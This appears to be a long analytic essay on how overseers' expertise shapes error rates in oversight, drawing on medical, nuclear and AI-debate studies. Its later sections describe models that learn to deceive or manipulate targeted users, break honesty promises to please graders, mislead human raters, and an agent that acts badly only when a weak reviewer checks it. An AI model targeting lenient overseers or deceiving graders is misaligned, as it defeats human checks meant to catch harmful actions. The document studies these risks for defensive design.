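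Other comparisons within medicine are similar. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, specialists missed 5.7% of findings and residents missed 7.6%, not a significant difference. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that, on a new kind of breast MRI scan, readers with relevant MRI experience caught 84% of cancers and those without it caught 82%. The gap was larger between readers who had attended an earlier training session (87%) and those who had not (80%), but keener or more able readers may have been more likely to attend.

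Some evidence does link experience to skill. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* tested radiology trainees who had been reading mammograms for seven months on average. The trainees caught 53% of the cancers, compared with 72% for radiologists who had held their posts for up to ten years. Chan and colleagues found that older radiologists, and those who read more chest X-rays, were more skilled. Skilled radiologists also spent longer on their reports, which suggests that their skill comes partly from effort.

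The studies may disagree partly because they differ in size. A study of 28 radiologists is too small to detect a modest benefit of experience that can show up across millions of X-rays. Molins and colleagues' results are compatible with high-volume readers having anywhere from 10% lower to 25% higher odds of a correct answer.

Experience can also seem to improve ability when it only changes how strict a person is. *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* compares three radiologists who looked for tuberculosis on CT scans, and reports that the more experienced ones missed fewer diagnoses. The false alarm rates make this much less convincing as evidence of better ability. The last column below is calculated from the two error rates.

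| Radiologist's experience | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Ability (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 27% | 18% | 1.5 |
| 15 years | 31% | 26% | 1.1 |
| 22 years | 16% | 37% | 1.3 |

The most experienced radiologist missed the fewest cases but raised the most false alarms, and the least experienced had the highest d′. Three people are too few to support conclusions about experience in general, but reporting only miss rates would have given the wrong impression even of these three. Similarly, in *Value of high-resolution full-field optical coherence tomography and dynamic cell imaging*, a senior radiologist caught 85% of cancers and a junior one 73%, but the senior raised false alarms on 51% of the healthy samples, compared with 30% for the junior.

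### Who benefits from AI help?

Overseers often have AI tools to help them, so a company might also want to know whose performance the tools will improve. Yu and colleagues compared radiologists' judgments with and without predictions from an AI model. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, and the researchers measured how far these estimates were from the correct ones on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect of AI ranged from reducing one radiologist's error by 1.4 points to increasing another's by 1.3. Without AI, their average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

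Yu and colleagues found that years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. When they combined these traits to separate radiologists expected to benefit more from those expected to benefit less, the two groups improved by almost the same amount, 0.07 and 0.09 points. The AI's accuracy mattered more, and its wrong predictions made radiologists perform worse.

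Even radiologists' accuracy without AI didn't reliably predict how much they would benefit from it. Those who had done badly alone improved the most, but people who do badly on a set of cases have often been unlucky as well as unskilled, and tend to do better the next time with or without help. Yu and colleagues removed this effect by measuring accuracy without AI on one set of cases and the benefit on another, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant. An oversight study that picks the weakest people in a short pilot and then gives them a new protocol could easily mistake the same effect for a benefit of the protocol. To avoid this, it should measure their starting ability again on new items.

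By contrast, a 2025 review, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI. In one, with 18 readers looking for lung nodules, AI help brought those with under five years' experience to a standard similar to that of readers with ten or more. The review grouped readers by experience rather than past scores, so luck in an earlier test doesn't explain its result. However, many of the studies had only one reader at a given level of experience, so the effect of experience can't be separated from that reader's peculiarities.

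### Journal editors and junior scholars

Judging an AI's research proposals would be less clear-cut than finding a tumour. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) asked people to sort short descriptions of management research into four levels of quality. The correct answer was the level of the journal that had published the work. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Forty-eight journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2% correct, and 174 junior scholars averaged 31.7%.

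Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy, but each editor rated only eight ideas, which makes any such relationship hard to detect. Some editors did worse than guessing, which is expected with so few ratings. If all 48 had the same 36.2% chance of being right on each idea, about seven would get at most one of the eight right.

The comparison also slightly favors the junior scholars. Gong and colleagues excluded junior scholars who spent less than a minute on each idea, but didn't apply this filter to the editors. The excluded scholars averaged 25.3%, no better than guessing. Taking the task seriously may have mattered at least as much as being an editor.

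Credentials therefore seem useful for telling trained people from beginners, but not for ranking people who have already qualified. A company can't assume that its newest reviewers are its least capable, so it would have to test every reviewer to find out who is.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Measuring an error rate also requires knowing the right answers. The mammogram researchers knew from laboratory tests which women had cancer, and the fingerprint researchers knew whose fingers had left the prints. For many things that AI overseers judge, such as the quality of a summary or research plan, the only available answer is another person's opinion.

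The editors in Gong and colleagues' study agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They roughly agreed on which ideas were better, but drew the lines between levels in different places. An idea's quality can also differ from the level of the journal that published it, so an editor who recognised an excellent idea in a minor journal would have received no credit.

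A judge can look accurate when compared with experts but inaccurate when compared with ordinary people, or the reverse. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five online workers had all rated. One AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the online workers'. The workers' combined ratings were reliable, so they seem to have been consistently judging something different from the experts rather than rating carelessly. The experts' ratings predicted the workers' ratings no better than the AI's scores did. A human overseer who thought like the experts would therefore also seem almost useless if the workers' ratings were the standard. Studies should say whose answers they treated as correct.

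Even acknowledged experts can be wrong, which distorts error rates measured against their answers. If a panel is wrong on 10% of items with two options, an overseer who is always right will appear to make errors 10% of the time, while one who makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel will get a perfect score. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research involves many tasks "without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a new model. The paper compares this with nineteenth-century physics, when most experts believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. A physicist who correctly doubted the aether would have lost marks on a test graded against those experts' answers.

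Planted faults avoid this problem, but an overseer who is good at finding them may be no better than other overseers at judging questions that experts disagree on.

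## Do results from novices carry over to experts, and the reverse?

Students and online workers are much easier to recruit than reactor operators or AI specialists, so researchers often test novices and apply the results to experts. A company might do the opposite and test a protocol on its own engineers before giving it to the public. Each direction needs its own evidence, because a protocol can help one group without helping the other.

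### Students and operators on two reactor simulators

In *Comparison of Error Rate Depending on Operator Expertise and Simulator Complexity*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2023) tested 36 operators from Korean nuclear plants and 36 nuclear engineering students. The operators were licensed or had considerable experience. The students knew the basics of how a plant works, so they were closer to trainees than to members of the public.

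The experiment used two simulators. Rancor Microworld is a simplified simulator of the main features of running a plant. The Compact Nuclear Simulator is based on a 900-megawatt Westinghouse plant and has more complicated controls. Participants handled normal operations, such as starting up the reactor, and emergencies, such as a failed component. Yang and colleagues counted any departure from the written procedure as an error, whether someone skipped a step, used the wrong control or acted too late.

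| | Students' error rate | Operators' error rate | p-value, students compared with operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex simulator | 1.68% | 0.51% | 0.001 |
| Simple simulator | 0.95% | 0.59% | 0.046 |
| p-value, complex compared with simple | 0.025 | 0.551 | |

In a study by Yang and colleagues, students made 77% more errors on the complex simulator than on the simple one, while operators did about equally well on both. A direct test also found that the simulator affected the two groups differently (p = 0.021). This p-value means that if there were no real difference between the groups in how the simulator affected them, a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time.

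The researchers would have found no difference between the simulators if they had tested only operators. Testing only students might have led them to conclude that the complex simulator would cause operators to make more errors too.

The comparison between simulators is imperfect because participants faced ten scenarios on the simple one and four different scenarios on the complex one, so the students may have struggled with the scenarios rather than the controls. Even so, something about the complex condition affected students more than operators. Familiarity could explain part of this, because the complex simulator is probably more like the plants where the operators work. Similarly, an experienced engineer might cope well with a complicated screen for reviewing code in a familiar programming language, but not with one for reviewing a new kind of AI output.

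Harmless shortcuts and mistakes that could damage the reactor count equally as errors, so the error rates don't show which group would cause more accidents.

### Different people make different errors

In an earlier experiment from the same research programme, reported in *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compared the errors of 20 operators and 20 students on the simple simulator. The students made more errors overall (78 in 8,307 opportunities, against the operators' 54 in 8,368), but the operators skipped more steps (16, against the students' 4). The remaining errors, 74 by students and 38 by operators, were things done wrongly.

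Testing only the students would have revealed little sign that people skip steps. The numbers are small, and one or two forgetful operators could account for much of the difference. The students also trained for three hours, compared with about two for the operators, and completed an extra practice scenario. Still, experienced people might plausibly skip steps they consider unnecessary. In AI oversight, an expert might not open the critique of a code change, whereas a novice might read it but misunderstand it.

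The simple simulator also changed the mix of errors. In a Korean database of operators' performance on full-scale simulators, 131 of 189 errors were skipped steps. On the simple simulator, most of the operators' errors were wrong actions. The overall error rate was about 0.6% on both kinds of simulator, but rates for the same type of task differed by up to about sixty times. Park and colleagues intend their student data to complement full-scale tests, not replace them.

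### Equal effort is a weaker claim than equal error

The NRC wants real operators in final control-room tests, but it has also used students in its research. Researchers at its Human Performance Test Facility follow a principle they call "equal but different". They simplify the simulator and the procedure until students experience about the same mental workload as operators.

*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 students with 18 operators who used the same type of touchscreen simulator. Participants checked instruments, watched for changes and adjusted controls. The two groups gave similar ratings on a standard workload questionnaire and did not differ significantly in heart rhythm, brain activity or blood oxygen in the brain. The operators reported significantly lower demands on some scales of a second questionnaire. With only 18 operators,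 a modest difference in the other measures could easily have gone undetected.

Another 30 operators worked through a more realistic emergency procedure on an analogue simulator. Twelve of them reported a high workload, compared with one of the 18 who used the touchscreen. So the students' workload resembled that of operators doing simplified tasks, but operators doing something closer to their real job often found the work harder.

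Even if students and operators had exactly the same workload, one group could make three times as many errors as the other. Lin and colleagues conclude that trained novices can help identify human factors problems, which is a reasonable use of them. If a permission screen overwhelms students, it deserves a closer look before specialists use it. But the students' results don't show how many dangerous requests the specialists would approve.

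### When the AI gives wrong advice

Experience seems to matter most when an AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
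|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

In RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*, the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job. When the suggestions were correct, their accuracy was less than three percentage points higher than that of the inexperienced radiologists. When the suggestions were wrong, it was 26 points higher, though they still got more than half of the ratings wrong.

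A test in which the AI is nearly always right would therefore hide most of the difference between the groups. With the 30% error rate in this experiment, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones 71%. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and people responded to its suggestions in the same way, the figures would be 77% and 80%. The inexperienced radiologists would look almost as good as the very experienced ones, even though they would be no better at catching the AI's errors than before.

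These exact percentages may not apply to everyday practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than to a product in use.

Testing people without AI can also hide differences between novices and experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Without AI, the inexperienced and the very experienced readers both rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable. When an AI wrongly flagged something on those scans, the share fell to 23% among the inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the true effects could be considerably larger or smaller.

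An October 2026 experiment found an equally sharp contrast between early and advanced trainees. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Each resident saw some correct estimates and some wrong ones. The ten residents early in their training recommended the right next step 77% of the time with correct estimates and 45% with wrong ones. The ten advanced residents did so 91% of the time with correct estimates and 89% with wrong ones.

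In the cases where the patient had cancer, wrong estimates cut the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%. A hospital that tested only the advanced residents would have concluded that wrong estimates do almost no harm.

These advanced residents resisted wrong advice much better than radiologists with 15 years of experience did in the mammogram experiment, even though the residents hadn't finished their training. The format may be the reason. The residents read descriptions of what the scans showed, so anyone who knew the guidelines could check the AI's estimate against the text, whereas the radiologists had to judge the images themselves. If so, resistance to bad advice depends on how easily a particular person can check a particular answer, and an expert who resists it on one task may not resist it on another.

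### A flaw that carried over from the public to physicians

Some errors depend little on knowledge of the subject. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, so they had the evidence to discover this.

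The 105 physicians in the final sample gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In another experiment, physicians failed to realise that the drug didn't work at all. Vinas and colleagues had earlier seen the same failure to learn among anonymous internet users.

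The physicians showed the same flaw that researchers had found in the general public. But because the disease was invented, they had no medical knowledge to apply, and they might have questioned the labels sooner if the drug had been one they prescribe every week. The result is good evidence that medical training doesn't remove a general weakness in learning from outcomes, though it doesn't show that physicians are as easily misled as other people about real medicine.

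### When experts ignore good advice

Experts' independence is a disadvantage when the AI is right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), an experiment on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners made a wrong final diagnosis despite a correct AI suggestion in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one when the AI's suggestion was correct, and non-experts were more likely to correct their mistakes after seeing the suggestion. The evidence for both differences is modest (p = 0.042).

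*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) reports how often doctors accepted an AI's diagnosis when they disagreed with it about images of the ear. Professors accepted it in 66% of these cases, junior residents in 80% and senior residents in 84%. Professors rejected the AI's diagnosis more often than senior residents did, but they were no more accurate when they rejected it. Their final answer was right in 11 of 26 rejections, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents.

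Experts may have fewer misses than novices but more false alarms. A company that tested an AI-assisted protocol only on novices could overlook the experts' false alarms, and one that tested it only on experts could overlook the novices' misses.

The benefit of AI help doesn't transfer reliably either. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of non-specialists' decisions about stroke treatment from 60% to 85%, but expert specialists did not improve significantly. The experts had little room to improve, so their result is poor evidence about whether the tool helps anyone else.

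*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 experiments and clinical studies. AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree in nine of them, non-experts gained more in six, and experts gained more in two. One of the nine was the experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which experience didn't predict which radiologists would benefit. The results may differ partly because the researchers drew the line between experts and non-experts in different places. Only two of the 45 studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, which is the comparison that matters most for oversight.

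### From today's novices to tomorrow's experts

Sandwiching experiments rely on a bolder inference, that if novices can use certain methods to supervise a model that knows more than they do, experts will be able to use the same methods on a future model that knows more than the experts do. This assumes that the gap between the overseers and the model stays the same, even though both change.

There is no obvious way to tell whether two gaps between overseer and model are equally large. Suppose a novice answers 50% of questions correctly and today's model answers 75%, while an expert answers 90% and a future model 99%. The novice is 25 percentage points behind and the expert only nine, so the expert's job looks easier. But the expert's job looks harder if we compare the odds of a right answer, which are three times as high for today's model as for the novice (3 to 1 against 1 to 1) and eleven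 times as high for the future model as for the expert (99 to 1 against 9 to 1).

The size of the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code, and gave the players chess-style ratings. Every protocol they tried succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

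The inference also assumes that novices and future experts have the same kind of gap in their understanding. A person who has never programmed can't tell what a line of code does. A senior engineer overseeing a much stronger AI can read the code, run it and test parts of it, and may fail to understand only one clever step. That would put the engineer in a better position than the non-programmer. But the non-programmer's questions all have answers in existing manuals, even if the rules of the experiment forbid consulting them, while the engineer has no manual to consult if the AI uses an idea that no human has had before.

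Finally, the novices need to face an AI that tries to mislead them about as skilfully as the future AI might. Today's commercial models often don't, and this was the main difficulty for a group at New York University.

### Non-programmers as judges of code

In most earlier debate experiments, the judges lacked only information. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that the New York University group wanted judges who understood less than the debaters, so it recruited five people who couldn't program. The group showed them a piece of code, an input and two possible outputs. In one question, the code counted the sentences beginning with "I", the input was "Hello world", and the possible outputs were 0 and 1.

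The five judges were novices in the subject but had experience judging debates for Khan and colleagues. Each judged both debates and consultancies and could search the web.

The first pilot used easy questions and GPT-4 Turbo. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 10 of 10 consultancies. The second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, and judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

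Judges therefore did slightly worse with debate. But according to the postmortem, this isn't a negative result for debate. Although the consultant could be defending the wrong answer, judges were rarely deceived and were right in 19 of 20 consultancies, so debate could have gained them at most one more correct answer.

The transcripts support this reading. Claude 3 Opus refused to argue for wrong answers when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and sometimes switched to the correct side. One consultant insisted that 14 was less than 5. Another defended the answer 1 for "Hello world" by appealing to the code's "abstract evaluative condition". On at least one easy question, a judge worked out the answer alone, so the gap in understanding was also smaller than the researchers intended.

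The judges were right 35 times out of 40 across both pilots, but the AI was bad at deceiving them. By the same argument, then, their accuracy isn't evidence that people can supervise an AI whose work they don't understand. The researchers had included consultancy partly to check whether the AI could deceive the judges. That check is only fair if it applies to good results as well as bad ones, because otherwise a researcher could explain away any failure while accepting every success.

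The judges' web searches also suggest why novices may be poor stand-ins for experts. The judges seldom searched, and sometimes entered only a variable name, which means nothing outside that piece of code. A programmer would know what to look up, or would run the code. If debate works only when judges can check individual claims, non-programmers could get nothing from a protocol that works well for engineers.

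### Overseers who are too weak to use the help

Experiments with AI judges show this second way that weak overseers can produce a null result. In an early test with small judges, such as GPT-5-nano, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate didn't meaningfully improve accuracy over consultancy. They and Naman Goyal then tried other pairs of models for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. Debate helped the judge in three of the five pairs.

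The size of the gap between the stronger model and the judge didn't explain which pairs benefited from debate. In two pairs, the stronger model solved about nine percentage points more of the programming problems than the judge. Debate helped the judge in the Qwen pair but not in the gpt-oss pair. It also helped in a Gemini pair with a gap of 50 points.

Two other conditions fitted the results better: the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. The judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise what the critic had said. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs.

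*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a June 2026 update, added mathematics problems. Debate now helped in five of eight combinations of models and subject. The gpt-oss judge benefited from debate in mathematics but hadn't in programming, so a null result in one subject may not carry over to another, even for the same judge. The weakest judges made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check something.

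If human overseers behave similarly, a protocol that fails with novices might succeed with experts who can check its claims. That possibility justifies retesting a failed protocol on more capable people before abandoning it, but not assuming that it would work.

Success with capable judges also does not prove that they were overseeing anything. The judge in the Qwen pair that benefited did much better when the critic was right than when it was wrong (recall of 0.88 compared with 0.47). Some of this gap exists because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge was mostly rubber-stamping. The critic was also free to give its honest assessment, and one commenter objected that this tests a better grading tool, not a contest with a dishonest AI. A protocol that works because the judge defers to an honest critic gives little reassurance about an AI that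 might be dishonest.

### Which conclusions carry over?

In *Toward a Consequential Validity Perspective for Selecting Participant Groups*, Lau and Boring (2022) doubt that any general rule exists for choosing participants, because a result's validity depends on the decision it informs. A study might conclude that a protocol has a flaw, that one protocol is better than another, or that a protocol fails at a certain rate, and these three kinds of conclusion are worth separating.

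A flaw found when testing novices probably affects experts too if it comes from the design, like a cut-off folder name in a permission prompt, or from a general habit of mind. If it comes from ignorance, as with the early-stage residents, it may not affect experts. A small follow-up test with experts can usually show whether it does.

A flaw found in tests with experts is likely to affect novices too, unless it comes from the experts' own habits, such as a nurse being used to dials that turn the other way.

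Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than finding one. If experts handle a protocol safely, that provides almost no reassurance that novices will. If novices handle it safely, that is more encouraging about experts, but testing novices can't reveal problems caused by long experience, such as skipping familiar steps or dismissing good advice.

Comparisons between protocols carry over when the feature that makes one better matters to both novices and experts. Lau and Boring describe a method of designing displays for unexpected events. It helped students on a small simulator, and later tests found that it also helped professional operators on a realistic simulator of their own plant. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, however, the difference between the simulators appeared only among students. If those simulators had been oversight protocols, a company that tested only experts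 would have seen no reason to prefer the simple one, and might have given novices the protocol that nearly doubled their errors.

The direct way to find out is to test both groups under both protocols. *The importance of assessing both expert and non-expert populations* adds that researchers need results from non-experts to separate the effects of expertise from those of the working environment. But it isn't safe to test only novices and experts and assume that everyone else falls in between. Lau and Boring report that medical students practising a surgical task became faster while their eye movements got worse by the usual measures, before both speed and eye movements reached their best.

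Failure rates carry over least well from novices to experts. A company that measures novices and applies a correction can still get the experts' rate wrong. On the simple simulator, the students' error rate was 1.6 times the operators'. Dividing the students' rate on the complex simulator by 1.6 predicts a 1.05% error rate for operators, about twice their actual rate of 0.51%, even though the people tested on both simulators came from the same two groups.

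A more cautious company might use the novices' rate only as an upper limit for experts. That limit would have held for the total error rates in both reactor experiments, but not for skipped steps, which were four times as common among operators as among novices. It also applies only if both groups oversee the same AI, because experts could miss a much stronger model's errors more often than novices miss those of today's model.

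## When does the weakest overseer decide the outcome?

Overseers' average error rate describes a protocol well only if nothing steers bad actions towards particular people. Suppose a company employs reviewers of three kinds to check an AI agent's actions. Weak reviewers make up 10% of them and miss 40% of bad actions, typical reviewers make up 80% and miss 10%, and experts make up the other 10% and miss 2%. If the company assigns actions at random, the overall miss rate is the sum, over the groups, of each group's share times its miss rate:

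0.10 × 40% + 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 2% = 12.2%.

A test on experts alone would understate this rate about sixfold, and a test on weak reviewers alone would overstate it about threefold. A test on typical reviewers alone would give 10%, which is slightly too low because weak reviewers make up a tenth of the workforce but account for a third of all misses.

The shares in the formula are each reviewer group's share of the bad actions, which can differ from its share of the staff. If weak reviewers work the night shift, and the agent makes twice as many bad requests per reviewer at night, the overall miss rate rises to 14.7%.

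The average error rate across overseers is the right measure when many small errors add up and any reviewer might get any item. This is usually true of rating answers for training, since one wrong label does little harm and the developer cares about the total. The average is much less useful when people each oversee their own agent, because a user who misses 40% of bad actions is not protected by another user who misses 2%.

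### If the AI can tell who is checking

Now suppose the agent misbehaves only when a weak reviewer is on duty. Then 40% of its attempts pass, and the other reviewers' skill makes no difference. Replacing every typical reviewer with an expert would cut the miss rate under random assignment from 12.2% to 5.8%, but 40% of the targeted attempts would still pass.

The agent doesn't need to recognise weak reviewers perfectly. For example, if 80% of weak reviewers and 10% of the others approve very quickly, and the agent acts on that cue, about 24% of its attempts pass.

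The weakest overseer can decide the outcome only if the AI has some information about its overseers and behaves differently because of it. Training can produce such behaviour towards users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed personal problems, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging harmful choices. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves. It encouraged those users' harmful choices and gave the rest appropriate advice.

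Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not reveal the change, because a model that behaves badly with 2% of people looks normal on average. Williams and colleagues also tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a flight-booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

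### What researchers have found since

A November 2026 experiment helps explain when training leads to targeting. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to please simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, and compared its replies with the forum's verdicts.

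When the model was trained without information about what users wanted, it became more lenient with everyone. Each time Zhang and colleagues raised the share of validation-seeking users by ten percentage points, the share of at-fault posters the model cleared rose by three to four points. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. Endorsement rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 among those who made no request. The model still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it had lowered its standard for taking someone's side.

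When the users' goals were visible during training, the model mostly targeted users who wanted validation. It sided with at least 96% of at-fault posters who said they wanted validation, and was stricter than before with the others.

If human raters behave like the simulated users, a developer who hides raters' identities from the model makes the outcome depend on the average rater rather than the weakest. The weak raters' influence then depends on their share of the pool, but it affects everyone who uses the model. This is a large extrapolation, because the evidence comes from simulated users and mostly from one seven-billion-parameter model.

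Other work shows that models respond to what they believe about their judges. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model. A version from late in the run broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model this sensitive to its grader might also adjust to a reviewer it knew to be lenient, although Højmark and colleagues did not test that.

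Evidence from real users is milder. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn "Love" reactions. The most aggressively trained version put "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, because affectionate goodbyes had earned "Love" reactions. The model used this crude trick on people in general.

Chatbots can also treat people differently without any sign that they are doing so strategically. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with various psychiatric vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. The chatbots behaved more worryingly towards these users than towards simulated healthy ones. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except xAI's Grok.

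*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) found that models gave less accurate answers to people who had weaker English, had less education or were from outside the United States. The gaps were widest for people with both little education and weak English. The models tested were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study AI chatbots provide less accurate information to vulnerable users*, so current models may behave differently. But if a model makes more errors for the people least able to notice them, the average miss rate understates the problem, even when the model isn't trying to exploit anyone.

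### Would this work on trained reviewers?

None of these experiments tested whether a model would misbehave only when the weakest of a company's reviewers was checking its work. Williams and colleagues think that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Raters who chat with the model before scoring it are an exception, since the conversation reveals something about them.

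Tricks that work on reviewers in general can still make them miss many more errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. After ordinary training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks but was more convincing. The evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems. This kind of training could raise the miss rate of all three groups in the company's pool, even if the model had no information about which group a reviewer belonged to.

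Reviewers inside a company may be easier to identify than anonymous raters. An agent that works with the same engineers every day can see their names on past approvals, how quickly they respond and what they tend to question. The company can reduce the risk by assigning a reviewer only after the agent has committed to an action, and by keeping reviewers' names out of the records the agent can read.

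### Two reviewers and repeated attempts

Requiring two reviewers to accept each action reduces the share of bad actions that pass, but the result depends on who is paired. If the company picks both reviewers at random and their errors are independent, 12.2% × 12.2%, or about 1.5%, of bad actions pass. If both are weak, 16% pass. A rule against pairing two weak reviewers would lower the worst case to 4%, for one weak and one typical reviewer. Adding a second reviewer also means rejecting more sound actions. If each reviewer rejects 10% of them, a pair will reject 19%.

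In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because some bad actions are harder to spot than others. Eckhardt and Lee proved the equivalent result for software decades ago. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* explains, if some inputs are more difficult than others, separately written versions of a program will tend to fail on the same ones, and a system that combines them will be less reliable on average than independence would suggest. For two reviewers drawn from the same pool,

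chance that both miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across actions.

Suppose a tenth of the agent's bad actions are subtle, and a randomly chosen reviewer misses 80% of those. To keep the overall miss rate at 12.2%, the reviewer must miss about 4.7% of the others. Two reviewers would then both miss 64% of the subtle actions and 0.2% of the rest, or 6.6% overall. That is more than four times the 1.5% expected if their misses were independent.

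Common habits of mind, such as the overconfidence of the freelancers in *Confirmation bias*, have the same effect. A second freelancer with the same habit would add little protection.

Training can make the overlap worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose the developer in the example trains away nine-tenths of the obvious bad actions and none of the subtle ones. Slightly fewer bad actions get through in total, but two reviewers now miss 34% of the bad actions that remain after training.

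The chance that at least one bad action passes also rises with the number of bad actions. The table below shows this chance for 20 bad actions, if errors on different actions are independent.

| Who must accept | One bad action passes | At least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2% | 33% |
| One typical reviewer | 10% | 88% |
| One weak reviewer | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| One reviewer, chosen at random each time | 12.2% | 93% |
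| Two random reviewers, independent errors | 1.5% | 26% |
| Two random reviewers, shared blind spots | 6.6% | 74% |
| Two weak reviewers, independent errors | 16% | 97% |

If a single success would be disastrous, even an all-expert workforce is not good enough. The miss rate would have to be about 0.26% per attempt to keep the chance of any success below 5% over 20 attempts.

These figures assume that the agent can keep trying after a rejection. If the company shuts it down the first time a reviewer catches it, a bad action can pass only if its first attempt does. The chance falls to 2% if an expert reviews that attempt, but it is still 40% if a weak reviewer does. Shutting the agent down therefore helps most when the agent can't choose who reviews its first attempt.

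### When a proof takes human error as an input

Some researchers want mathematical guarantees about oversight instead of measured averages. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves that, under certain conditions, the chance that a person ever accepts a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the AI uses. One condition is a limit on how often the person makes mistakes.

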